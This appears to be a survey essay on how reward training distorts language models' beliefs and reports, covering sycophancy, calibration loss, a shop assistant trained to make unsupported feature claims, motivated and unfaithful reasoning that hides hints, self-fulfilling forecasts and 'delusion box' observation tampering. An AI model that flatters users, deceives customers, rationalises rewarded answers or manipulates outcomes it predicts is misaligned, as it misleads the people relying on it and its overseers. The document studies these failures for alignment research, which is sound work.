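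Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model, Mistral-7B. The base version and a version trained to imitate good answers, both trained with a proper scoring rule, were fairly well calibrated. A third version, also trained on comparisons between preferred and rejected answers, was much less well calibrated. This suggests that the type of training matters more than the amount.

OpenAI reported a loss of calibration in GPT-4, which it released in 2023. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still describes this loss as a general effect of training models to follow instructions and please raters, even when their accuracy improves. It also reports an argument by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks make the problem worse because they give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, so a model scores better by guessing, however little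 it knows.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites research showing that the confidence such models state in words is better calibrated than the probabilities with which they produce their answers. A model might give the same answer 50 times out of 50 and still say, when asked, that it is about 60 per cent sure. Training would then have changed how it answers without destroying its information about how likely it is to be right.

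A related experiment tested whether models could produce outputs in specified proportions. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports results for OLMo-2 at successive stages of training, all of which its developers have released. The base model misplaced a 0.236 share of its probability. That share rose to 0.321 after the model learned to imitate good answers, 0.411 after it learned from comparisons, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. These figures measure what a model produces when asked to vary its output, which may not reflect what it understands, just as a person who can't produce random numbers may still understand what random means. They also show that reward isn't the only cause of the rise, since the first increase came from imitation.

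Poor calibration can occur without training by reward. When Nakkiran and colleagues let base models reason through mathematics problems before answering, the models became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up a much smaller share of the 50 answers than its accuracy warranted. The models could not predict their answers until they had worked through the problem, so the explanation for good calibration no longer applied.

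### Agreeing with the user

A model is sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear. In the best-known early study, Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people tend to prefer answers that match a user's beliefs, even after allowing for how truthful the answers are. If a reward model learns this preference, training with it will teach the language model to agree with users who are wrong.

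Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They report that sycophancy persists even in leading systems and often becomes stronger after training on human preferences. In that training, developers usually reward good answers but penalise the model for moving too far from the base model, with the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the penalty. Caplin and Leahy's wishful thinker faces the same trade-off, and the solution has the same form. The ideal result of training is that

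new probability of an answer ∝ its probability in the base model × exp(β × its reward),

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β measures how strongly the reward counts against the penalty. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) accordingly describes such training as redistributing probability among things that the base model could already have said.

Suppose a user holds a false belief that the base model would agree with 20 per cent of the time, and training gives agreement a reward 1 higher than correction. The trained model will agree 40 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 83 per cent at β = 3. If correction has the reward 1 higher instead, the trained model will agree 8 per cent of the time at β = 1. The result also depends on the base model's rate of agreement. If that rate is one in a thousand, the trained model will agree only about 2 per cent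 of the time at β = 3, even when agreement has the reward 1 higher.

A reward model can score corrections higher on average and still make a language model more sycophantic. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, scores 5. Agreeing answers then average only 0.5. Under weak pressure (β = 0.1), agreement falls slightly, from 20 to 19 per cent. But at β = 1 it rises to 59 per cent, because the exponential weighting heavily favours the few charming answers. Levine's uncorrected planning algorithm overrated gambles for the same reason.

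Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken opinion to factual questions. They generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where agreement scored higher, and less sycophantic where correction did. Companies may use better reward models than the public ones, so the percentages may not apply to their products.

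A model is sometimes right to change its answer after hearing a user's opinion. Suppose its information favours answer A over answer B by three to two, and the user prefers B. If users who offer an opinion on such questions are right three times in four, the odds become two to one in favour of B, and the model should switch. The change in its answer alone is not enough to distinguish this from flattery. The experiment with reward models avoids this problem because the researchers knew the correct answers. A reward that favours an answer known to be wrong gives the model a reason to agree that has nothing to do with evidence.

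It isn't clear why people prefer answers that agree with the user. They may find agreement kinder, or they may share the user's misconception and think they are rewarding the truth. In either case, the process starts with people's wishes or mistakes. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models will become more sycophantic if the people who ask the questions also rate the answers.

### Indifference to truth

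The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for statements made with no concern for whether they are true. A liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it, but a bullshitter doesn't. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) investigated whether rewarding a model for pleasing people makes it indifferent to truth in this sense.

In the main experiment, an AI assistant helped customers in a simulated shop. Each customer wanted a particular feature, such as support for 5G, but could see only the prices. The researchers sometimes told the assistant that the cheapest product had the feature, sometimes that it didn't, and sometimes nothing about the feature. They recorded how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature. The figures below are for Llama-3-8b, a small language model, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded immediate customer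 satisfaction.

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the three situations are equally common, then before training, a customer who heard the claim could be 73 per cent sure that the assistant had information to support it. After training, the figure falls to 39 per cent, only slightly above the 33 per cent the customer could have assumed without asking. Raters still gave more than 80 per cent of the trained assistant's answers the highest score. False or unsupported claims increased most when the assistant knew nothing about the feature, much as people show more bias when the evidence is unclear.

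Liang and colleagues also tried to measure what the model believed. They asked it a multiple-choice question about the feature and recorded the probability it gave each option. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the strength of the correlation between these probabilities and the model's claims to customers. A model scores near 0 if its claims consistently match its beliefs or consistently reverse them, as a liar's would, and near 1 if its claims are unrelated to its beliefs. Training raised the index by about 0.29. The trained model made many more claims even when its multiple-choice answers gave them a low probability, so Liang and colleagues conclude that it had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth, more than confused about it.

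This is plausible, but the multiple-choice answers are also outputs of the model, and training can distort their probabilities. They may reflect what the model believes better than its claims to customers do, but they don't show it directly. The gap between the answers and the claims is still informative, because if training had simply made the model believe that every product had every feature, its answers should have changed along with its claims. The experiment also rewarded instant satisfaction, and customers who rated the assistant after unpacking the product would presumably be harder to please with a false claim.

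### Reasoning towards a rewarded answer

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They asked what happens to that reasoning when a model's training conflicts with its instructions. They borrowed the idea of motivated reasoning from Kunda's work on people.

The researchers trained copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct on everyday choices. Some questions offered a benefit now or a larger one later. Others offered a safe option with a middling outcome or a risky one that might turn out better or worse. For each question, the model wrote 16 responses, each with some reasoning followed by a recommendation. In one copy, a response scored 1 if it recommended the immediate benefit and 0 otherwise. In another, it scored 1 for recommending the delayed benefit. The researchers did the same with the safe and risky options. Responses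 with the wrong layout received a small penalty. After each round, an algorithm made the highest-scoring response to each question more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely. Training ran for ten rounds, with 230 to 238 training questions in each setting and about 60 more for testing.

During testing, Howe and Carroll told each model to reason through and follow a list of principles that favoured the option it had learned not to recommend. As training went on, the models followed the principles less often, and their reasoning became more strained. One model was supposed to choose whatever brought the greatest long-term benefit but recommended the immediate one. It justified this by misinterpreting a principle about being helpful, and dismissed the larger benefit by saying that the person might not need it in a year.

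The researchers had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). The ratings rose over the ten rounds in every setting. One of the researchers also rated 50 responses from the eighth round of one setting, in which a model trained to prefer immediate benefits was instructed to prefer delayed ones. His ratings were identical to Gemini's in 27 cases and within one point in 46. In one case, one gave a 1 and the other a 5. This is good agreement for such a subjective judgment, but it comes from one rater and one setting. The researchers also ran each experiment only once, so they could not say how much the results would vary between runs.

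The most informative comparison is between two models trained in opposite directions, one rewarded for caution and the other for taking risks. Each gave reasons for the behaviour that had been rewarded, even when its principles favoured the opposite. Both began as copies of the same model and were trained on the same questions, so their different conclusions can't be due to different opinions before training. Experiments on political reasoning usually have difficulty ruling out earlier opinions, but Mayraz's experiment on wheat prices also avoided this problem.

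The reward depended only on the recommendation and the layout, so it did not directly favour bad reasoning. But the algorithm adjusted the whole response. If a response that favoured the immediate benefit scored highest, the reasoning that led to it also became more likely. Over ten rounds, this would select for reasoning that tends to end in the rewarded recommendation, whether or not the model has anything like a wish.

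Part of the effect may also come from the instructions. In the main version of the test, the model had to say what it thought the right answer was before it went through the principles. People tend to defend an answer they have just committed to, and the model may have done the same. When Howe and Carroll removed this step and told the models to follow the principles strictly, the models did so more often. In most settings, however, training still made them less obedient and increased the motivated reasoning, though less consistently.

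These models were also judging a question of values, whether to take a benefit now or later, rather than a question of fact. They mainly misjudged what their principles required, which is closer to a lawyer stretching a contract than to the shipowner misjudging his hull. Such reasoning can still mislead a reader. After reading it, a small language model sometimes approved a violation that it had caught when it saw only the answer.

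Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, in which the written text fails to reflect how the model arrived at its answer. Clifford's shipowner was sincere, so a transcript of his thoughts would have been accurate even though his reasoning was bad. If he had decided to send the ship out for the money and then composed an argument about Providence for the inquiry, the argument would have been unfaithful. The text does not always show which of these a model has done, so other researchers have looked at the model's activations.

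### Whether the answer comes before the reasoning

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tested whether they could predict that a model would rationalise before it wrote anything. They gave three small models, Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, algebra, science and common sense. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with a hint favouring one option. Some hints said that an expert had chosen the option, some presented it as the model's own earlier answer, and some marked it as correct in a label that looked hidden. The researchers looked only at cases in which the model's reasoning never mentioned the hint, and they counted the reasoning as motivated if the model switched to the suggested option.

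Probes trained on the activations from just before the reasoning began could predict, but not reliably, whether the model would switch to the hinted option. Given one case in which it would switch and one in which it wouldn't, the probes gave the higher score to the case with the switch between 65 and 82 per cent of the time, depending on the model, the questions and the hint. Guessing would succeed 50 per cent of the time.

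This doesn't show that the model has already chosen its answer. The probe might instead detect that a question is hard for the model, and models are more likely to follow hints on questions that are hard for them. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes rely on and whether those features cause the behaviour.

They also tried to read the hinted option itself from the activations. When Qwen answered general-knowledge questions with an expert's hint, the best-placed probe identified the option 99 per cent of the time at the start of the reasoning, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing in the middle, and 95 per cent at the end. The hint therefore seems to become important again as the model approaches its answer, although the text never mentions it. But in Qwen and Gemma, probes could usually identify the hinted option at the end even when the model had rejected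 it, so being able to read the option there doesn't show that the model followed the hint.

The models followed the hints most often when the prompt presented the hinted option as their own earlier answer. This fits *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, which reports that models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when a user supplies it. The models also followed hints more often on common-sense questions than on algebra, where a bad argument is harder to construct. Kunda's account of human reasoning would predict this difference.

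The word "motivated" applies only loosely to this experiment. The models had no reward at stake during the test, and an expert's opinion is evidence, so some switches may have been reasonable. The problem was that the models presented their conclusions as if the hint had played no part.

A model can also settle on an answer early without any motive. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They trained probes to predict a model's final answer from each point in its reasoning, and also interrupted the reasoning to make the model answer at once. They compared both methods with another language model that read the reasoning so far and reported whether it had reached a conclusion.

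On easier questions, which mostly tested recall, the probes could often identify the final answer almost from the start, well before the text revealed it. In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer stayed at 90 per cent or more throughout. When asked what the phrase "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence hardly changed. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

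On difficult science questions, by contrast, the probes began close to chance, and their accuracy rose as the written reasoning progressed. The contrast with easier questions was very clear in DeepSeek-R1 and weaker in GPT-OSS. Even on the easier questions, some reasoning seemed to affect the answer. In response to a question about Python code, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning first leaned towards an answer that was correct for an older version of the language, then identified the difference, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time. Passages in which the model reconsidered or backtracked were about half as common per step in responses where the probe was highly confident throughout as in other responses.

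Reasoning written after an answer is settled isn't always rationalisation. A schoolboy who knows that seven eights are 56 may still write out the working because his teacher expects it. Reasoning is motivated only if something other than evidence fixed the answer, and a probe that predicts the answer can't show what fixed it.

### Whether the model believes what it says

A model trained to please people may believe one thing and say another. The shop experiment supports this best, because the assistant's claims differed from its multiple-choice answers. The finding that overconfident models can give better estimates of their accuracy when asked in words also supports it. On this reading, the trained assistant resembles a salesman more than Clifford's shipowner, because reward affects what it says and leaves its beliefs mostly alone.

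Howe and Carroll's experiment gives only weak support to the opposite view, that reward changes beliefs. Their models worked through the principles and found support for their conclusion, as a sincere person with a bias would. But a model that learned to write from sincere people could produce such reasoning without believing it. To show that the models' beliefs had changed, one would need to find the same distortion in situations where it would not help them earn reward.

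Liang and colleagues cite Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu, who hold that AI systems have no beliefs in any meaningful sense and that the indifference to truth lies with their designers. Liang and colleagues reply that we can speak of a model's "effective belief", meaning how it internally represents reality, and its "effective intent", meaning the outcomes it prioritizes. This is reasonable if it helps to predict what the model will do.

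A more specific reason for doubt is that reward training adjusts a model's probabilities to bring about good ratings. In a base model, the probability of the next words works like a forecast, because training corrects it to match what people wrote. Reward training therefore moves it from the direction of fit of a belief towards that of a desire. Suppose a trained model outputs "the ship is sound" in 80 per cent of its answers. It may have started at 60 per cent and been rewarded for that answer, or started at 80 per cent and received no reward. Nobody can tell which from its answers alone, just as nobody could tell from their bets that the owners Hale and Marsh had different credences.

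Developers have an advantage over anyone who studies people, because they can keep a copy of the base model for comparison. If the base model outputs "sound" 60 per cent of the time, the odds have risen from 1.5 to 4. In the ideal case described by Shapira and colleagues, the ratio of these odds measures the effect of the reward on this answer. But real training only approximates the ideal, and the base model's 60 per cent is a prediction of what people would write about such a ship. If most surveyors work for shipowners, that figure may overstate the chance that the ship is sound, even before any training by reward.

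A better test would extend the comparison between models trained in opposite directions to matters of fact. Researchers could reward one copy of a model for calling ships sound and another for calling them unsound, then give both an unrewarded task that depends on the state of the hull, such as setting an insurance premium or deciding how many pumps to carry. If the two copies gave opposite verdicts but set the same premiums, reward would have changed only what they say. If the first copy also set lower premiums and chose fewer pumps than the second, that would be strong evidence that it had come to believe its ships were sound. If it set premiums suited to a sound hull but chose enough pumps for a rotten one, it might have no single belief about the ship.

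## Predictions that change what they predict

Training that rewards a language model for pleasing people gives it a reason to say things its information doesn't support. Rewarding accuracy seems safer, since a proper scoring rule gives a forecaster its best expected score for stating its real credence, as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. But sometimes holding or announcing a belief changes whether it is true.

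### James's climber

In his essay "The Sentiment of Rationality", William James imagines climbing in the Alps and getting into a dangerous position that he can escape only by a terrible leap. He has never made such a jump, so he has no evidence that he can. If he is confident, his feet will be steady and he may well get across. If he is afraid, or has just read Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* and thinks it would be sinful to rely on an untested assumption, he will hesitate until he is exhausted, jump in despair and fall.

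In 2013, the philosopher Hilary Greaves formulated a similar case precisely. Suppose the climber's chance of success always equals how confident he is that he will succeed. His desire to live can then make him more confident without making him misjudge his prospects, as with the cancer patient whose optimism improves her chances. His belief comes from what he wants, but once he holds it, his knowledge of how confidence affects his chances is good evidence for it.

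An evidentialist may object that this evidence comes too late. While the climber is afraid, his fear is evidence that he will fall, so he cannot raise his credence from 0.3 to 0.9 by reasoning from the evidence he has. This is right if he can do nothing about his fear. But if he knows that he can calm himself indirectly, by breathing slowly and remembering other jumps, he can predict that he will be confident when he leaps, and this prediction already supports a high credence. He can still be overconfident. If complete certainty would give him only a 90 per cent chance, then by being certain he overestimates his chances by 10 points, though the mistake may save his life.

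A climber who wanted only to have accurate beliefs would be as happy to be sure of falling as to be sure of getting across. In Greaves's version, his chance of getting across equals his credence that he will, so a credence of x has an expected penalty of x(1 − x) under Brier's rule. The penalty is 0.21 at 0.3, 0.09 at 0.9, and zero at both 0 and 1.

### Self-consistent forecasts

Public forecasts can affect outcomes on a much larger scale. In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave a mathematical account of what they called performative prediction, in which people act on a prediction and so change the predicted outcome. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) connects this with earlier sociology on how economic theories shape markets. The standard example is the Black-Scholes-Merton model, a formula for pricing options, which became more accurate as traders began to use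 it.

Let p be the probability a forecaster announces, and f(p) the probability that the event happens once people have heard the announcement. A forecast is self-consistent if f(p) = p. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) use self-consistency as their standard of honesty, because a forecaster can still believe a self-consistent forecast after announcing it.

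If small changes in the announcement have only small effects, at least one forecast is self-consistent. Otherwise there may be none. In the Bible, Jonah announces that Nineveh will be destroyed, its people repent, and God spares the city. Suppose they would repent only if the announced probability of destruction were at least 0.5, and that repentance would lower the actual probability from 0.9 to 0.1. Any forecast of 0.5 or more would be too high, and any lower forecast would be too low.

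Several forecasts may also be self-consistent. Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability that a bank will suffer a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. If the published figure is below 0.7, most depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 0.40. If it is 0.7 or higher, many panic and the chance is 0.95. Both 0.40 and 0.95 are self-consistent, so the newspaper could honestly publish either.

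The expected Brier penalty is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 for the first forecast and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the second. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy therefore does better by announcing a 95% chance of a run, although doing so more than doubles that chance. It can do this without stating a probability it doesn't believe.

Such a forecaster favours predictable outcomes, which may be good or bad. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a bank for which the self-consistent forecasts of a run are 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90. The expected penalty under Brier's rule is 0.09 at both 0.10 and 0.90, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer a bank that will probably survive to one that will probably suffer a run.

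Checking the forecaster's calibration would not reveal the problem. The newspaper in the first example would be calibrated whether it always announced 0.40 or always announced 0.95, because runs would follow 40 per cent of the time in the first case and 95 per cent in the second. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can meet a much stricter standard of calibration and still have the highest possible loss once the effects of its predictions are taken into account.

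### Why proper scoring rules lose their guarantee

If an event has a probability of q, the expected Brier penalty for announcing p is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term measures how far the forecast is from the truth, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. A forecaster that can't influence the event can reduce only the first term, by forecasting honestly. But if q depends on p, the forecaster may gain more by making the event predictable than it loses by misstating the probability.

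Suppose the chance of a run is 0.3 plus half the announced probability. The only forecast that matches the chance it produces is 0.6, with an expected penalty of 0.24, all of it from uncertainty about the outcome. If the forecaster instead announces that a run is certain, the chance rises to 0.8. The forecast is then wrong by 0.2, which adds 0.04 to the penalty, but the part from uncertainty about the outcome falls to 0.16. The dishonest forecast therefore has a lower expected penalty, 0.20 instead of 0.24.

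Switching to another proper scoring rule doesn't solve the problem in general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule fails in some case of this kind, even when exactly one forecast is self-consistent. They also prove that if the relationship between forecasts and outcomes is smooth and drawn at random from a wide range of possibilities, an honest forecast strictly between 0 and 1 almost never gets the best score.

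This happens because a small misstatement adds very little to the penalty. In the example, announcing 0.62 instead of 0.60 raises the chance of a run to 0.61. The forecast is then wrong by 0.01, which adds 0.0001 to the penalty, while the second term falls by 0.0021.

Even if raising the announced probability of an event by 10 percentage points raises its real probability by only 1 point, the best-scoring forecast under Brier's rule can be wrong by as much as 5 points. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 randomly generated cases with five possible outcomes. The distance between the best-scoring probabilities and the true ones averaged 0.10. For comparison, two forecasts that are each certain of a different outcome are about 1.41 apart.

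For yes-or-no events, they found scoring rules that make the error arbitrarily small if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But these rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, so a system trained with one might learn to make fine distinctions near two-thirds and only rough ones near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had earlier presented a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation of yes-or-no events, but only under particular assumptions about how forecasts affect them.

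Another possibility is to ask for conditional forecasts, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proposes. For example, the newspaper could publish two probabilities of a run, one if the central bank promises to lend the bank money and one if it doesn't. If the newspaper influences depositors only through the central bank's decision, neither probability depends on what it publishes.

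But the forecaster may still gain by lying. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.05 with the promise and 0.40 without it. The forecaster would prefer the central bank to make the promise, because the result would then be easier to predict. It could exaggerate the danger of doing nothing, and if the central bank made the promise, nobody would find out whether that forecast was right. Oesterheld and colleagues cite a 2010 proof by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm that proper scoring rules can reward false forecasts when someone uses them to choose what to do. A later proposal was for the decision maker to choose partly at random, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested, but few central banks would be willing to do this.

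Developers could instead try to make the forecaster care about the bank by adding a penalty of 0.5 whenever a run happens. In the example with two honest forecasts, the total expected penalty would then be 0.44 for announcing 0.40 and 0.52 for announcing 0.95, so the forecaster would prefer to announce 0.40. But in the example where 0.6 is the only honest forecast, the added penalty would give it a reason to lie, because it would do best to announce no chance of a run when the real chance would be 0.3.

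### Wanting the world to be predictable

Abram Demski's short story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (2019) explores these problems. In the story, a company is building a machine that will predict anything people ask about. An intern worries that if the machine predicts that stocks will rise, the prediction will make them rise. Several answers might then be correct, and the machine would need some way to choose among them.

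The other characters disagree about whether this is a danger. A mathematician points out that the machine only adjusts its outputs to be more like what it has observed, rather than planning to get a good score. It might never settle on a self-consistent forecast. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, in which traders profit by knowing things that others don't. A trader who can influence events has a reason to cause something that only he expects. In a similar real case, some users of the betting site PredictIt published fake polls to fool other forecasters.

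Demski later wrote that he did not confidently endorse any of the characters' predictions. The story shows how a wish to be accurate can become a wish to make the world predictable, at least to oneself. Anscombe's detective, who writes down what a shopper buys, is supposed to correct his list when it doesn't match the basket. If someone paid him for every match, he could instead earn the money by adding a missing item to the basket.

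Greaves describes an even stranger case, in which a wish for accuracy gives someone a reason to believe something obviously false. Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the others has a 0.5 probability of coming out. If she is certain that the first child is not there, all ten will come out. If Emily believes what she sees, her expected Brier penalty is 0.25 for each of the ten, or 2.5 in total. If she instead believes that the first child is not there, she gets a penalty of 1 for that belief but can predict the other ten perfectly.

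Few people would say that Emily ought to disbelieve her eyes. The children are in effect offering her a bribe of accuracy instead of money. As Hieronymi said of other bribes, this bears on whether the belief would be good to have, not on whether it is true. Fitting one's beliefs to the evidence is therefore a different aim from having the most accurate beliefs overall, though the two nearly always require the same thing.

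### The delusion box

An agent can also make the world look the way it wants by tampering with its own senses. In 2011 the AI researchers Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined giving highly intelligent agents a "delusion box" that would let them change their observations before receiving them. They argued that an agent that wanted reward would use the box to maximize its reward signal. One that wanted to observe a certain result would make itself observe it, and one that wanted to predict its observations correctly would make them easy to predict. An agent that wanted knowledge would have no lasting use for the box, since it could learn nothing from observations it had written itself.

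This resembles wishful thinking, but the agent need not believe anything false. Suppose a shipowner cares only about receiving reports that his ship is sound, and bribes a surveyor to write them. He correctly expects a favourable report, and if asked about the ship itself, he could still say it had a 0.6 chance of being sound. Clifford's shipowner misjudged his evidence, whereas this one has paid for evidence he knows is worthless. His desire is at fault, because he wants a good report instead of a sound ship.

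The difference matters for preventing these failures, because a wishful thinker would do better if he weighed the evidence correctly, but an agent that wants only certain observations would use better reasoning to find the delusion box sooner. One failure can also lead to the other. If the owner forgot that he had bribed the surveyor, he would trust the reports and sincerely believe his ship was sound.

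### Training that ignores a forecast's influence

Developers could try to keep a forecaster from manipulating outcomes by training it as if its forecasts had no effect. They would record what happened after each forecast and adjust the system so that it would have given that outcome a higher probability. The adjustment treats the outcome as something that would have happened anyway, so in effect the system gets no credit for making its forecasts come true.

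Suppose again that the chance of a run is 0.3 plus half the announced probability. If the system first announces 1, runs occur 80 per cent of the time, so training moves the forecast to 0.8. Runs then occur 70 per cent of the time, the forecast moves to 0.7, and so on until it settles at 0.6, where it matches how often runs occur. Reinforcement learning could instead teach the system to announce that a run is certain. This would happen if the system tried many forecasts and repeated whichever got the best average score.

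Oesterheld and colleagues show that several methods of the first kind lead to self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions. They reach a similar result for prediction markets in which each trader has little influence on the price. They think an AI system trained this way could be safer, because it would be honest and would not choose among self-consistent forecasts to serve any goal.

Developers can also keep forecasts from influencing outcomes during training by showing them only to an automatic scoring program, so the system has no chance to learn that its forecasts affect outcomes. But people will read its forecasts once it is in use, and its developers may later retrain it on events those forecasts helped cause. Preventing the system from modelling itself isn't a complete solution either. It might learn that some AI system's forecasts usually come true, predict that system's forecast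 and give the same one, without identifying that system as itself.

Demski's main objection is that a forecaster may have a great deal of influence even if it ignores that influence. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example of a bank with three self-consistent forecasts, a system that repeatedly corrected its forecast would go from 0.59 down to 0.10, but from 0.61 up to 0.90. A difference of 0.02 in its first forecast could decide whether the bank was likely to survive, even though the system would not have intended either result.

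Its errors would not reveal the harm either, since, as King and Mertens (2023) point out, self-fulfilling prophecies produce no error signals. Suppose 200 customers each want a loaf, but a shop predicts that it will sell 100 and orders only 100. It will sell all of them, so its forecast will look perfect.

Demski suggests that forecasting systems should tell people when several forecasts would be self-consistent, and leave important choices among them to people. He also thinks that such systems will have to take some responsibility for their influence, because a belief that others can see is partly a decision. Another researcher replied that a system can choose among self-consistent forecasts without distorting its beliefs. Any of them would be accurate in the ordinary sense, so whatever makes the choice acts as a preference.

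This seems right, and it puts the newspaper in much the same position as James's climber. An editor who publishes 0.10 because she doesn't want people to lose their savings is not lying if 0.10 and 0.90 are both self-consistent, but she is lying if 0.6 is the only self-consistent forecast. She can't tell which situation she is in without knowing how readers will respond. Explaining the choice to them may not help, because an article saying that a run will be likely only if people expect one may also frighten depositors.

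*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* objects more generally to treating this as a search for a stable forecast. It argues that all applied machine learning changes what it predicts, and that institutions should keep responding to those changes. For the bank, that could mean insuring deposits, which would give customers who expected a run less reason to join it. A forecast of 0.95 might then no longer be self-consistent, and the newspaper's forecaster would have less power to cause a run, whether or not its training accounted for that power.

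## Designs meant to keep an AI system's beliefs independent of its goals

Deposit insurance reduces the harm that a forecast can do, but it leaves the forecaster as it was. Developers can also try to build a system whose goals have no influence on its beliefs. We can state this aim exactly. If someone changes the system's goal and keeps its evidence the same, its credences should not change. Let P_A and P_B stand for the system's credences when it has goal A and when it has goal B. Then

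P_A(claim | evidence) = P_B(claim | evidence)

for every pair of goals and every claim whose truth doesn't depend on the goal.

### How to test for independence

Suppose researchers make two copies of a system that reads ship surveys. One copy is rewarded when a ship sails, and the other when it stays in port. Both read the same survey, and the researchers compare their credences that the ship is sound. If the copy rewarded for sailing has a credence of 0.7 and the other has 0.5, the difference in goals has produced a gap of 0.2.

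The researchers must ask about something the copies cannot affect, such as the hull's current condition. The copies ought to disagree about whether the ship will sail tomorrow, because they will give different advice. The researchers should also assign the goals at random, as Mayraz did with his Farmers and Bakers. If companies with good ships tended to choose the system that favours sailing, its goal would be evidence about the ships it inspects. If training instils the goals, both copies must learn from the same records, or they will have different evidence. The copies must also not gain by misreporting, so the researchers should again use an unrewarded task, such as setting an insurance premium.

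A system that gave every ship a credence of 0.5 would pass the test, so the researchers would also need to check accuracy, for instance with Brier's rule. The test does not detect how goals influence what a system investigates, because both copies receive the same survey. But value-equivalent models, which represent only what matters for reward, could still fail, because each copy might have learned to ignore a different part of the survey.

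### A predictor without goals

One way to keep goals from influencing an AI system's beliefs is to build a system without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. It has a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Developers would train it on an objective that doesn't depend on its interactions with the world. People could use it for research, or to check the plans of separate AI agents and block any plan that was too likely to cause harm. LawZero, a non-profit whose research Yoshua Bengio leads, has adopted as a design principle the idea that a system can understand the world without preferring any particular outcome.

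Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop the design further in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, starting with the training data. A program would sort the records before training to keep the predictor from imitating the wishes and sales talk in human writing. Direct measurements, proven statements and the results of computations would count as facts. Most other records would show only that a particular person said something on a particular date. The predictor would have to judge separately whether the person was right in order to explain the remark.

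Suppose builders call every sound ship sound, but also call four in five unsound ships sound. If 60 per cent of ships are sound, builders will call 92 per cent of all ships sound, and a model that imitates them will do the same. When a builder calls a ship sound, a predictor that looks for explanations of builders' statements will raise the probability that the ship is sound only from 60 per cent to about 65 per cent.

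In one design, a predictor learns to approximate the probabilities that follow by Bayes' rule from a fixed prior and a fixed set of records. Developers may not reward it, penalise it or choose between versions of it based on the effects of its predictions. They can only add the outcomes to the records used in a later round of training.

The 2025 proposal was to prevent self-fulfilling forecasts by having the system predict what would happen if it did not exist or had no influence. In the later design, the system instead predicts what would follow from publishing each possible forecast. If more than one forecast would be accurate once published, such as a 10 per cent and a 90 per cent chance of a run on a bank, separate software chooses between them by rules that people can inspect. The rule might be to choose the less harmful forecast, which is still a preference, but one that a person has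 written down.

A predictor without goals has no goal for researchers to vary in a test, so Bengio and colleagues imagine exchanging possible futures instead. The futures must share the same past and have been equally likely beforehand. The predictor must give matching answers before and after the exchange, a requirement they call consequence-invariance. In their example, a marker moves one step left or right along a line at each turn. If the predictor announces a probability from 0.25 to 0.75 for a step to the right, that becomes the true probability. A predictor with the goal of moving the marker to position 5 could announce 0.75 whenever the marker was to the left of 5 and 0.25 whenever it was to the right. These forecasts would be accurate but would also push the marker towards 5.

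Consequence-invariance rules this out, because left and right are interchangeable in the example. If the predictor gives a 0.75 probability of a step to the right at position 3, it must give 0.25 at position −3. The predictor whose goal is to get the marker to 5 gives 0.75 at both, so it fails. But a predictor that steers the marker towards 0 would pass, because its forecasts have this symmetry. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and describe consequence-invariance as a specification for the design, not a practical test of a finished system.

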